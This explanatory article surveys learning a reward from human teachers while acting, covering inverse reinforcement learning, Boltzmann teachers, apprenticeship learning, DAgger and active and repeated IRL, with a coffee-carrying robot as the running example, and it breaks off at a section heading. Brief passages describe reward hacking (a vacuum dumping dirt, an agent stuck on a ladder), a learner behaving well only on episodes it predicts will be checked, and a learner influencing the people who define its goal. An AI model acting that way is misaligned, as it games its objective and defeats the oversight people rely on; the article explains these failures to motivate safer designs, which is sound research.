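# Learning a reward from teachers while acting on one's own policy

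## What it means to learn a reward while acting

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system works out what it should aim for from what people do, choose or correct. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. In chess, the designers can write the reward down as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) contrasts chess with richer domains, where nobody can state the value of every situation in advance and a slightly wrong reward can lead to very bad behaviour. In an old textbook example, a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for picking up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

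A system that learns its reward from people often has to start work before it has finished learning. For example, a household robot may have to carry coffee from the kitchen to the table by one of two routes. The route on the right is quicker but crosses a rug, while the one on the left goes around it. Only the owner knows how much a stain would matter. As the coffee cools, the robot can watch the owner carry a few cups, ask the owner, hand over the cup, or choose a route based on its best guess.

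In this example the owner is the teacher, which means a person or policy that knows the reward, can judge behaviour by it, or acts well enough to learn from. Papers also call the teacher an expert, advisor, mentor or human. The robot is the learner, which has to act without knowing the reward, or without knowing how to earn it safely.

### The decision problem

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (where the robot stands, whether it holds a cup), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state once the robot acts, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A policy, written π, is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action given the situation. Its value is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

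V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away adds 7.29 to the sum. An optimal policy maximizes V, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An episode is one run of the task, such as a single trip to the table, after which the situation resets.

Researchers write the reward as R(s, a; θ), where the unknown reward parameter θ determines which reward function is the true one. It can be a single number, such as the penalty for a stain, or all the weights of a neural network. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the human observes θ but the robot does not, and both know the prior probability of each value. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a known part that belongs to the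 task and an unknown part, θ, that the human brings to every task. A car may receive its task reward for parallel parking and still box in its neighbours, because courtesy towards other drivers is part of θ.

The learner starts with probabilities over θ, called its prior. It updates them after each thing the teacher does, and the result is the posterior, the learner's belief given everything it has seen so far.

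What the learner loses in the meantime is its regret, the shortfall against some benchmark added up over time:

Regret(T) = Σ [ V(benchmark) − V(πₜ) ], summed over episodes t = 1 to T

The benchmark may be the best possible policy or the teacher's policy. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) compares the learner with a mentor who may be suboptimal, and measures performance during learning, so a disaster along the way counts even if the final policy is good. Theorists usually want sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T. If regret equals the square root of T, it is 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000, so the average regret per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

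### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that behaviour pursues some reward and infers that reward from the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived three algorithms for IRL and found that, in every version of the problem they considered, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Economists have long worked on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, in which they infer a worker's or a shopper's preferences from a record of decisions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that under standard assumptions the two fields use the same probabilistic model.

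Suppose the robot watches the owner take the left route every morning for a year. The owner may be protecting the rug, may like the window on that side, or may be avoiding a loose floorboard on the other. Each explanation is a different θ that makes the left route optimal, and a second year of watching would not distinguish them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, so that reward fits any behaviour. Amin and colleagues make the general point that watching one task can never identify θ, because infinitely many reward functions yield exactly the observed policy.

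Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to every reward raises the value of all policies equally. Potential shaping gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum of rewards, the first move adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts from s₀ loses that same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

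The ambiguity matters when the learner leaves the task in which it learned. If the rug is moved to the window side, a robot that attributed the reward to the window will walk across the rug. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test. Data are good enough for a purpose if every reward that fits them gives the same answer for that purpose. The robot's data are good enough for copying the owner in the old room, but may not be good enough for planning a route through a new one.

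Demonstrations in new environments can help distinguish between candidate rewards. For rewards that depend on the state alone, Amin and colleagues prove that two candidates agree on the optimal policies of every possible task only if they differ by a constant, so a varied enough set of tasks can reveal any other difference. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch similarly show that when a teacher's choices are partly random, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, resolve the ambiguity.

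A learner with only one task can still pick a single reward by a rule of thumb or keep the whole posterior over rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes the first approach, choosing the reward that most widely separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the posterior, because a single best guess hides both the uncertainty that comes from having few demonstrations and the uncertainty that would remain even with an unlimited number. Keeping the posterior takes more computation. Most earlier methods that did so worked only on small problems, while theirs learns from the raw pixels of video games.

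### Teachers who sometimes choose badly

Real owners sometimes walk across their own rugs. A learner that assumed perfect teachers would have to read each lapse as proof that the rug does not matter. The common remedy is the Boltzmann teacher, who picks better options more often without always picking the best:

P(c | θ) = exp(β R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(c′; θ)), summed over all available options c′

Here R(c; θ) is the total reward of option c, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. When the options are single actions within a longer task, Q(s, a) replaces R.

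Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this formula to many kinds of human behavior. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have taken. Switching the robot off is a choice between the robot stopping where it is and continuing its plan, so a switched-off robot should conclude that its plan was the worse of the two. To use the formula, the learner has to know which options the person was choosing among. It cannot observe these directly, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong inference about θ.

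With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β R(c₁; θ)) leaves

P(c₁ over c₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(c₁; θ) − R(c₂; θ)]))

At β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from paired comparisons. A reward difference of 0 gives an even split, a difference of 1 gives a 73% preference for the better option, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the standard basis for reward models trained on human judgements of a language model's answers. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. Only reward differences enter the formula, so the constant stays undetermined, as it did in IRL. The scale is also undetermined, because doubling every reward and halving β changes no probability.

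A Boltzmann teacher's mistakes carry information about the reward. If the teacher takes the better of two routes 73% of the time, that frequency indicates how much better the route is, which a learner couldn't tell if the teacher always took it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann policy only if they differ by potential shaping, or by shifting reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. An optimal teacher's behavior is consistent with more rewards, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number, for example, doesn't change what the teacher does.

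All of this depends on people erring in the way the formula predicts, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. The formula predicts that mistakes vanish as the stakes rise, but tired or distracted people press the wrong button at any stakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Van Roy raises the deeper problem that people judge a short clip by where it seems to be heading, while the model assumes they judge only the reward inside the clip. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and an agent trained on such comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. A teacher who knows that someone is watching may also change their behavior to demonstrate something, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show can be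 better for both teacher and learner than the teacher behaving as if alone.

### One update of the belief

Let θ₁ mean that the owner minds about the rug and θ₂ that the owner does not much care, and let the robot start out thinking them equally likely. Under θ₁ the owner goes left with probability 0.8, and under θ₂ with probability 0.3. The robot sees the owner go left once. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ₁ | left) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

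After a second left move, the probability of θ₁ is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09), or about 88%. Each left move multiplies the odds on θ₁ by 8/3, and each right move multiplies them by 2/7. If the owner then moved right, across the rug, the probability would drop to 67%. This calculation treats the moves as independent given θ, so it overstates the evidence if the owner goes left out of habit.

We can also use these numbers to calculate the expected loss from acting too early. With β = 1, the 0.8 corresponds to a reward advantage of about 1.39 for the left route under θ₁, and the 0.3 to an advantage of about 0.85 for the right route under θ₂. After observing one move, the robot's best choice is to go left. If θ₂ is true, it loses 0.85, and since θ₂ still has a probability of 27%, the expected loss is about 0.23. Observing a second such move reduces the expected loss to 0.10.

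### Act, watch, ask or defer

Acting on the current estimate requires nothing from the teacher, but the learner makes an expected 0.23 mistakes per trip in the example for as long as its belief stays the same. Some mistakes are much worse because they are permanent, and a situation where one can happen is called a trap.

Watching avoids those mistakes but takes up the teacher's time and shows the learner only the situations the teacher gets into. A robot that has watched only clean trips round the rug hasn't learned what to do when it drifts onto the middle of it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how such errors compound, as one mistake leads the learner into an unfamiliar situation where another is more likely. Its algorithm, DAgger, has the learner act while an expert supplies the right action for each situation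 the learner reaches. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the early rounds blend the expert's decisions with the learner's, so a poor first policy does less harm.

Asking can resolve the robot's uncertainty. In the coffee example, a reliable answer is worth up to 0.23 for a single trip, or up to 23 if the robot faces a hundred trips and would learn nothing otherwise. But each question interrupts a person. The essay *human in the counterfactual loop* notes that human time is expensive and human answers come slowly, so a fast machine cannot ask before every decision. Christiano and colleagues trained their agent with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions.

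Deferring means letting the teacher choose an action, or a run of actions, for the learner. It is the safest option when the teacher is competent, but it limits the learner to the teacher's standard, and deferring forever saves no one any work. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* therefore requires the rate of queries to fall towards zero over time.

### Three types of episode

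Many protocols decide episode by episode who acts and whether the teacher gives feedback. In some episodes the teacher acts and the learner records what happens. In others the learner acts, and the teacher then rates the episode, compares it with another, or demonstrates a better way to act. In the rest the learner acts without feedback. The learner saves people effort in these last episodes, so a good protocol makes them the large majority.

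Leaving episodes without feedback is safe only if they resemble the ones that people check. If the owner gives feedback only on Mondays, when the table happens to be clear, the robot learns little about crowded tables. A learner that can predict which trips will be checked could also behave well on those and carelessly on the others. Choosing the episodes at random removes both problems. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a scheme that randomly selects cases for labelling after the learner has made its decision. As long as the learner cannot predict the selection, it cannot tell checked cases from unchecked ones, and good average behaviour on the checked cases carries over to the rest.

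The guarantee is weaker for rare disasters. *Human in the counterfactual loop* suggests consulting a person with a probability of perhaps 0.001%. At that rate, a human would see an error that occurs once in a thousand decisions only about once in a hundred million decisions. The proposal tries to compensate by having the system predict, for every decision, what the person would have said, so catching these errors depends on how accurate the predictions are.

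The choice of who acts can also be random. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), a random draw before each episode determines whether a human mentor takes over. The probability that the mentor does so increases with how much the learner expects to find out from the mentor, and falls to zero as there is less left to learn. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) applies much the same rule to single time steps.

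### Hidden rewards and visible ones

In several versions of the problem, the learner never sees the reward. In apprenticeship learning, it tries to match the teacher on measurable features of behaviour, such as steps taken on the rug. In repeated tasks with a teacher who corrects mistakes, it never sees θ. In assistance games, the human and machine share the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learner doesn't see the reward either, so a reward model is fitted to human judgements and a policy is trained on it. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on games that have a score, but withheld the score from the learner and used it only to grade the result. A learner that never sees the reward can go wrong while every number available to it looks good. It may also be able to influence the people whose reactions define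 its goal.

A learner that delegates single actions to an advisor, or hands control to a mentor at random times, by contrast receives a reward signal and can see how well it has done. But it doesn't know the value of actions it hasn't tried, some of which may be very valuable and others ruinous. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with formal regret guarantees essentially rely on trying every possible behaviour, which doesn't work when some errors cannot be undone. The learner sees a disaster in its reward only after it has happened, so it needs the teacher to warn it beforehand.

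## Apprenticeship learning and random mixtures of policies

A learner that never sees the reward can still compare its behaviour with the teacher's, feature by feature. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the standard version of this approach, called apprenticeship learning. Its main example was highway driving, in which a good driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and much else. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to write down how much each of these should count.

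### Matching the teacher's features

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s) = θ · φ(s)

Each feature φᵢ(s) is a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise. The learner knows the features and how its actions change the state. It doesn't know the weights θ, except that their absolute values add up to at most 1.

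The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals it can expect of each feature:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

This is a list of k numbers. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, V(π) = θ · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value whatever θ is, even if they rarely choose the same action. The learner estimates the teacher's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations, and then runs a loop:

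1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Call that margin t.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy to maximize the reward w · φ(s), compute its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the loop as a contest between a classifier trained to distinguish the teacher from the learner and a policy trained to pass as the teacher. The vector w represents the clearest remaining difference between teacher and learner, and it need not resemble θ.

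Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds. This bound does not depend on the number of states, although that number affects how long each round takes. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) shows that the loop still converges when step 4 finds only a nearly optimal policy. It also gives a quantum version whose time per round grows with the square root of the number of features and of actions, but rises much more steeply than in the classical version as the tolerated error shrinks.

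### A coin flip at the start of the episode

In the earlier example of the robot that carries coffee past a rug, one feature could be the share of the trip spent on the rug and the other the share spent on bare floor, with no discounting. The owner cuts across a corner of the rug and spends half the trip on it, so μ_E = (0.5, 0.5). The robot's first policy takes it straight over the rug and scores (1, 0), which is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 from μ_E.

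The weight vector that best separates them is (−0.71, 0.71), which penalizes rug and rewards floor. A policy trained on it stays off the rug and scores (0, 1), which is again 0.71 from the owner. When the loop returns to step 2, any weights that rank the owner above the first policy also rank the second policy above the owner. The largest possible margin is therefore 0, and the loop stops with neither policy closer to the owner than the robot was at the start.

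The robot can instead flip a coin every morning to choose one of the two policies and follow it for the whole trip. Its feature expectations are then 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), an exact match. It has to flip the coin at the start of the episode. If it flipped at every step, it might set out across the rug and turn back, and its feature expectations might not be the average of the two policies' feature expectations.

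The same thing happens in larger problems. Training on a reward that is linear in the features tends to produce policies at the extremes of what is achievable, while the policy of a teacher who compromises falls between those extremes. In the example, cutting the corner is optimal only if rug and floor count equally, and then every other route is optimal too. When the loop stops, the teacher's feature expectations lie within ε of some weighted average of the feature expectations of the learner's policies. A standard optimization finds the weights, which are then used as the probabilities of drawing each policy, and k + 1 policies are always enough.

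A designer who doesn't want to randomize can inspect the policies and choose one. The stopping rule ensures that, whatever θ is, at least one policy in the collection does as well as the teacher to within ε. If the owner hates stains, the policy that avoids the rug does even better than the owner's own habit. But the robot can't tell which policy is good enough, so someone who knows the reward has to pick it.

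### What the match guarantees

Let π̃ be a mixture whose feature expectations lie within ε of the teacher's. Then

|V(π_E) − V(π̃)| = |θ · (μ_E − μ(π̃))|

≤ ‖θ‖ × ‖μ_E − μ(π̃)‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The length of θ is at most 1 because the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1.

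This proof does not use the trial weights w. The learner can match the teacher without identifying θ, so the ambiguity of IRL does no harm as long as the task stays the same. If the true reward also depends on something the features leave out, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest resulting error in any state's reward.

The guarantee covers average reward, and a single episode can be much worse. Suppose θ = (−0.5, 0.5), so that a trip entirely on the rug has a reward of −0.5 and a trip entirely on the floor has a reward of 0.5. The owner gets 0 on every trip. The robot gets 0.5 on about half its mornings and −0.5 on the others. Its average is the same as the owner's, but about half its trips are worse than any of the owner's. This matters a lot if one bad trip can ruin the rug.

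Many different mixtures can match the same teacher, and the loop returns whichever it happens to reach. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) removes this arbitrariness by choosing the most random distribution over behaviour that still matches the teacher's features, with the same performance guarantee. When each action has only one possible outcome, this distribution follows the Boltzmann teacher's formula, applied to whole routes.

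Abbeel and Ng show that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With k = 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value) and δ = 0.05, that is about 19,000. Their experiments needed far fewer. In one, one of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad, and the method ran for 30 rounds per style on 15 features. In the "nice" style, the driver spent 60% of the time in the right lane and hit nobody, and the learner's figures were almost identical. In the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the learner hit slightly more than its teacher and spent 32% of the time in the middle lane, compared with the teacher's 47%. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so the test could only show that the learner's driving resembled the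 teacher's.

### Doing better than the teacher

The proof bounds the gap in both directions. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that a learner with this guarantee does almost as well as its teacher and also almost as badly. Their remedy uses something designers often know. Nobody can say exactly how bad a collision is compared with a minute's delay, but everybody knows that collisions are bad. Suppose, then, that the designer defines each feature so that more of it is better, which means that the true weights are never negative, and scales the weights to sum to 1. The learner then plays a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the weights least favourable to it:

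v* = max over mixtures ψ of [ min over weights w of w · (μ(ψ) − μ_E) ]

The value of the game, v*, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the opponent has to choose first. Once the weights are fixed, the best policy for them is at least as good as the teacher's. If the learner can beat the teacher on every feature, v* is positive. Suppose the features are keeping off the rug and keeping the coffee hot, the owner scores (0.5, 0.5), and some mixture scores (0.7, 0.6). The opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on hot coffee, and the robot is still 0.1 ahead. Syed and Schapire's algorithm returns a mixture with V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε.

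The algorithm begins by weighting all features equally and trains a policy on those weights. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the teacher, trains another policy, and repeats. At the end it picks one of the trained policies uniformly at random. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the 2004 method.

All of the improvement comes from knowing which features are good. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good should include both the feature and its negative. If every feature is paired with its negative, the opponent can punish any departure from the teacher, so v* falls to 0 and the learner copies the teacher.

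In a driving simulator, a fast teacher who didn't care about collisions hit 1.1 cars per second. The 2004 method reproduced that rate exactly, while the new one drove just as fast and hit 0.5. Another teacher drove slowly and tried to hit cars, at 2.23 per second. The 2004 method again copied the teacher, while the new method drove at medium speed without hitting anything. The new method did the same with no teacher, so the fast teacher's demonstrations led to more collisions than having none. This is because the true reward might depend on speed alone, so to meet its guarantee the method has to match even a reckless teacher's speed.

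### Demonstrations between the learner's own attempts

So far the teacher has demonstrated at the beginning and then left. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) also begins with demonstrations, but its learner then tests itself against them. The known and unknown parts of the problem are also reversed, so the learner is given the reward but has to find out how its actions change the world, as when it learns to fly a helicopter. Standard algorithms for this problem deliberately visit unfamiliar situations, which can crash a helicopter.

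Abbeel and Ng's learner never explores on purpose. It builds a model of the helicopter from the pilot's flights, finds the best policy under that model, and flies it. If the policy gets about as much reward as the pilot did, the learner stops. Otherwise it adds data from its failed flights and fits the model again, without new demonstrations. The model is already accurate where the pilot usually flies, so it predicts the pilot's reward correctly, and it predicts at least as much reward for the learner's policy. If that policy does clearly worse in reality, it must have reached situations where the model is wrong, and the failed flights supply data about those situations. The model can be wrong in this way only a limited number of times, and Abbeel and Ng prove a polynomial bound on the number of rounds. However, their proof requires a number of initial demonstrations that grows with the cube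 of the number of states and the fifth power of the episode length.

A learner can learn from a failed attempt only if it gets close enough to success to find out what went wrong. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) gives the example of a combination lock with n binary switches. A learner on its own may have to try all 2ⁿ settings, about a million for 20 switches, but a teacher can show it the answer by opening the lock once. In an earlier protocol, from *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010), the learner runs an episode, and the teacher may then demonstrate from the same starting point. The learner sees the rewards in both its own episodes and the teacher's, so this isn't IRL, and the learner may end up better than the teacher.

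Under that protocol, a teacher who steps in after every poor episode wastes demonstrations on things the learner could have worked out alone. The 2011 version therefore has the learner state its expected reward before each episode. In the simplest case, the teacher demonstrates only if that figure is more than ε/2 below what the teacher would earn. A learner that overestimates its reward gets no help, because acting and earning less than expected will correct the estimate. A learner that underestimates it gets a demonstration, because it would never try the better behavior on its own. Walsh and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations depends on how many of these pessimistic mistakes the learner can make.

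In one test, the learner stacked blocks and had to discover both the conditions under which each action works and how often it succeeds. A single demonstration was enough to teach the conditions in 28 of 30 trials, and the learner found the success rates by practice. In another test, the teacher was an expert at shooting a monster but ignored nearby berries that also gave reward. The learner discovered the berries on its own, then reported a low expected reward because it couldn't hunt, and received hunting demonstrations over the next several episodes. It ended up both hunting and gathering berries. This approach assumes that the learner can tolerate failure. An overconfident learner heading for a cliff would get no help under this rule. One response is to hand control to a mentor at random, with guarantees about safety.

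### DAgger and compounding errors

A learner could train a classifier to predict the teacher's action in each state, without learning a reward. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire (2010) prove that the resulting loss in value is at most proportional to the square root of the classifier's error rate, or to the error rate itself if the teacher is close to optimal. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100 therefore shrinks the bound by a factor of 10 with an ordinary teacher and 100 with a near-optimal one.

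These errors also compound over the length of a task. Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets everything wrong from then on. Over 100 steps, it gets about 37 wrong on average, compared with 1 if it could recover immediately. The number of bad steps at first grows roughly with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* presents *DAgger*, an algorithm that aims to reduce this to linear growth.

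In round t of DAgger, the policy in control is a mixture, which *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes in the form

πₜ = pₜ π_teacher + (1 − pₜ) π_learner

At each step, the teacher acts with probability pₜ, and otherwise the learner does. The teacher labels the states visited, and the learner trains a new policy on these labels and those from all earlier rounds. Over the rounds, pₜ falls, so more of the data comes from states the learner reached through its own mistakes, and the labels there show how to recover. Unlike the coin flip in apprenticeship learning, this draw happens at every step and only while gathering data, after which the learner acts alone.

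In tests, DAgger learned to steer in the racing game *Super Tux Kart* from a human player and to play *Super Mario Bros.* from a near-optimal planning program. It did better than earlier imitation methods in both games. The method is demanding for a human teacher, who has to say what they would do in situations they would never have got into, often without being in control themselves. It also doesn't learn a reward, so if the owner moves the rug, a robot trained this way has only its old labels to rely on.

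### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

DAgger collects labels in the states the learner visits, whereas in active IRL the learner chooses the situation from which it wants a demonstration. A teacher can also choose demonstrations for what they will teach, as in assistance games. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) combines the learner's active choice with a posterior over rewards. The learner names a starting state, a Boltzmann teacher demonstrates from there, and the learner updates its posterior before picking the next starting state.

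Bajgar and colleagues show that a learner can fail if it asks for demonstrations wherever the teacher's next action is hardest to predict. Their test world contains a jail that nobody can leave, where all actions are equally useless. A Boltzmann teacher acts at random there, so its actions stay unpredictable however often the learner watches. An earlier method based on this rule never stopped asking for demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing.

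Another rule, asking where the learner is least sure of the teacher's action probabilities, can pick the wrong state. Suppose that in state A the first action is worth either 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1, while in state B each action is worth either 2 or 3. The learner already knows what to do in state A but not in state B. At β = 2, though, its uncertainty about the teacher's action probabilities is 1.0 bits in state A and 0.86 bits in state B, so it would ask about state A.

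In the method of Bajgar and colleagues, the learner requests demonstrations to find possible mistakes in its own policy. For each state and alternative action, it classifies the loss from keeping its current choice as one of three types: no loss, a loss smaller than ε(1−γ), or a larger one. The true class is unknown because it depends on the reward. The learner draws many possible rewards from its posterior, simulates what the teacher would do under each, and requests a demonstration from the state where it expects to learn most about these classes. It continues until its policy is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

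As long as no policy meets this standard, Bajgar and colleagues prove, there is some state where a single demonstration is expected to provide at least this much information:

δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4 |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S|)

The learner's initial uncertainty about the classes is at most ln 3 × |S| |A| (|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Dividing this uncertainty by the information per demonstration gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations. This was the first such limit for active IRL with teachers who make mistakes, but it is extremely loose. For 100 states with four actions each, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations.

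In practice the method needs very few demonstrations. On a grid of 100 squares with random rewards and two possible starting points, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the standard for ε = δ = 0.1 after 50 queries, each revealing one action of the teacher, and had zero regret. The plain version, which the proof covers, did no better there than an earlier method that queries the teacher where the learner's plausible losses are largest. On a smaller grid where episodes could start anywhere, that earlier method roughly matched the new ones. In the world with the jail, the new methods found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

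A learner of this kind can surpass its teacher without being told which features are good, because a Boltzmann teacher sometimes picks an inferior action, which the learner can avoid once it has learned the reward well enough. But the learner must be given the teacher's rationality β in advance, and the experiments used simulated teachers in small grid worlds. The learner must also be able to place the teacher in any state, which is easy in a driving simulator but not feasible on a motorway if that state is a skid.

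## Repeated tasks in which the teacher corrects mistakes

Amin and colleagues' learner acts first, in one task after another, and the teacher demonstrates only when the learner does badly. A learner that asks for demonstrations before it acts takes up the teacher's time even in situations it would have handled well. The hidden part of the reward is the same in every task, so what the learner finds out in one task should help it in the next. For example, a person cares about health, money and the law both when getting coffee and when driving to work.

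### The protocol

In task t the true reward is

Yₜ(s) = Rₜ(s) + θ(s)

Here Rₜ is the known task reward and θ is the hidden part, which gives each state a number between −1 and 1. Adding a constant to θ makes no difference, so Amin and colleagues set θ to 0 in one reference state. They also rescale values so that a policy's value is an average reward per step.

For each task, the learner proposes a policy. If the policy's value is within a tolerance ε of the optimal value, the teacher does nothing. Otherwise, the learner has made a mistake, and the teacher demonstrates an optimal policy. The aim is to keep the total number of mistakes small, and therefore the number of demonstrations.

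### Tasks that the learner chooses

Suppose first that the learner can invent the tasks and the teacher demonstrates in every one. Amin and colleagues use a simple world where the only choices in each state are to stay forever or move to the reference state, which is worth 0. The teacher stays in state s if R(s) + θ(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. By choosing R(s), the learner can test whether θ(s) is above or below any number.

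Let the state be "standing on the rug", with θ = −0.3. The learner knows only that θ lies between −1 and 1.

- With R = 0, the total is −0.3 and the teacher leaves, so θ lies between −1 and 0.
- With R = 0.5, the total is 0.2 and the teacher stays, so θ lies between −0.5 and 0.
- With R = 0.25, the total is −0.05 and the teacher leaves, so θ lies between −0.5 and −0.25.

The interval starts with width 2 and each demonstration halves it, so after eight demonstrations its width is 2/2⁸ ≈ 0.008. The learner needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations to find θ to within ε. The number of states doesn't affect this bound, because each demonstrated policy covers every state and the learner can run a separate search in each one at the same time.

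This is a strong result, but few learners have so much freedom. A household robot, for example, can't present its owner with an invented world in which staying in one place forever earns a bonus of 0.25.

### Tasks that arrive in any order

In the second case the learner doesn't choose the tasks, and an adversary may even choose them to cause as many mistakes as possible. Amin and colleagues describe each policy by a list x of d numbers, the shares of (discounted) time it spends in each state other than the reference state. The policy's value is then (R + θ) · x, a weighted sum like the one over feature expectations in apprenticeship learning. If the reward depends on features of the state, d is the number of features instead.

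Their learner uses the ellipsoid algorithm, a method from linear programming. It keeps track of an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that must contain θ.

1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid that contains every possible θ.
2. In each task, follow the policy that would be best if θ were at the centre c.
3. If the teacher is satisfied, keep the ellipsoid as it is.
4. After a mistake, compare the learner's policy x with the teacher's policy x*. Keep only the half of the ellipsoid where (θ′ − c) · (x* − x) ≥ 0, and draw the smallest new ellipsoid around that half.

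Suppose the coffee robot is unsure how to value time on the rug and time outside a room where a baby is asleep. On one route, it spends half the trip on the rug, x = (0.5, 0). On the other, it spends half the trip outside the baby's door, x = (0, 0.5). The task reward slightly favours the rug, with R = (0.2, 0). The centre starts at (0, 0), so the robot crosses the rug. If the true θ is (−0.8, −0.2), the rug route is worth −0.3 and the other is worth −0.1, so the owner corrects the robot. The robot then discards every θ′ under which the rug route is better.

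A cut of this kind never discards the true θ. The teacher's policy was better by more than ε, and the learner's policy was the best one for c, so

(R + θ) · (x* − x) > ε

(R + c) · (x* − x) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the task reward and leaves (θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε, so θ is in the half that the learner keeps.

### Counting the mistakes

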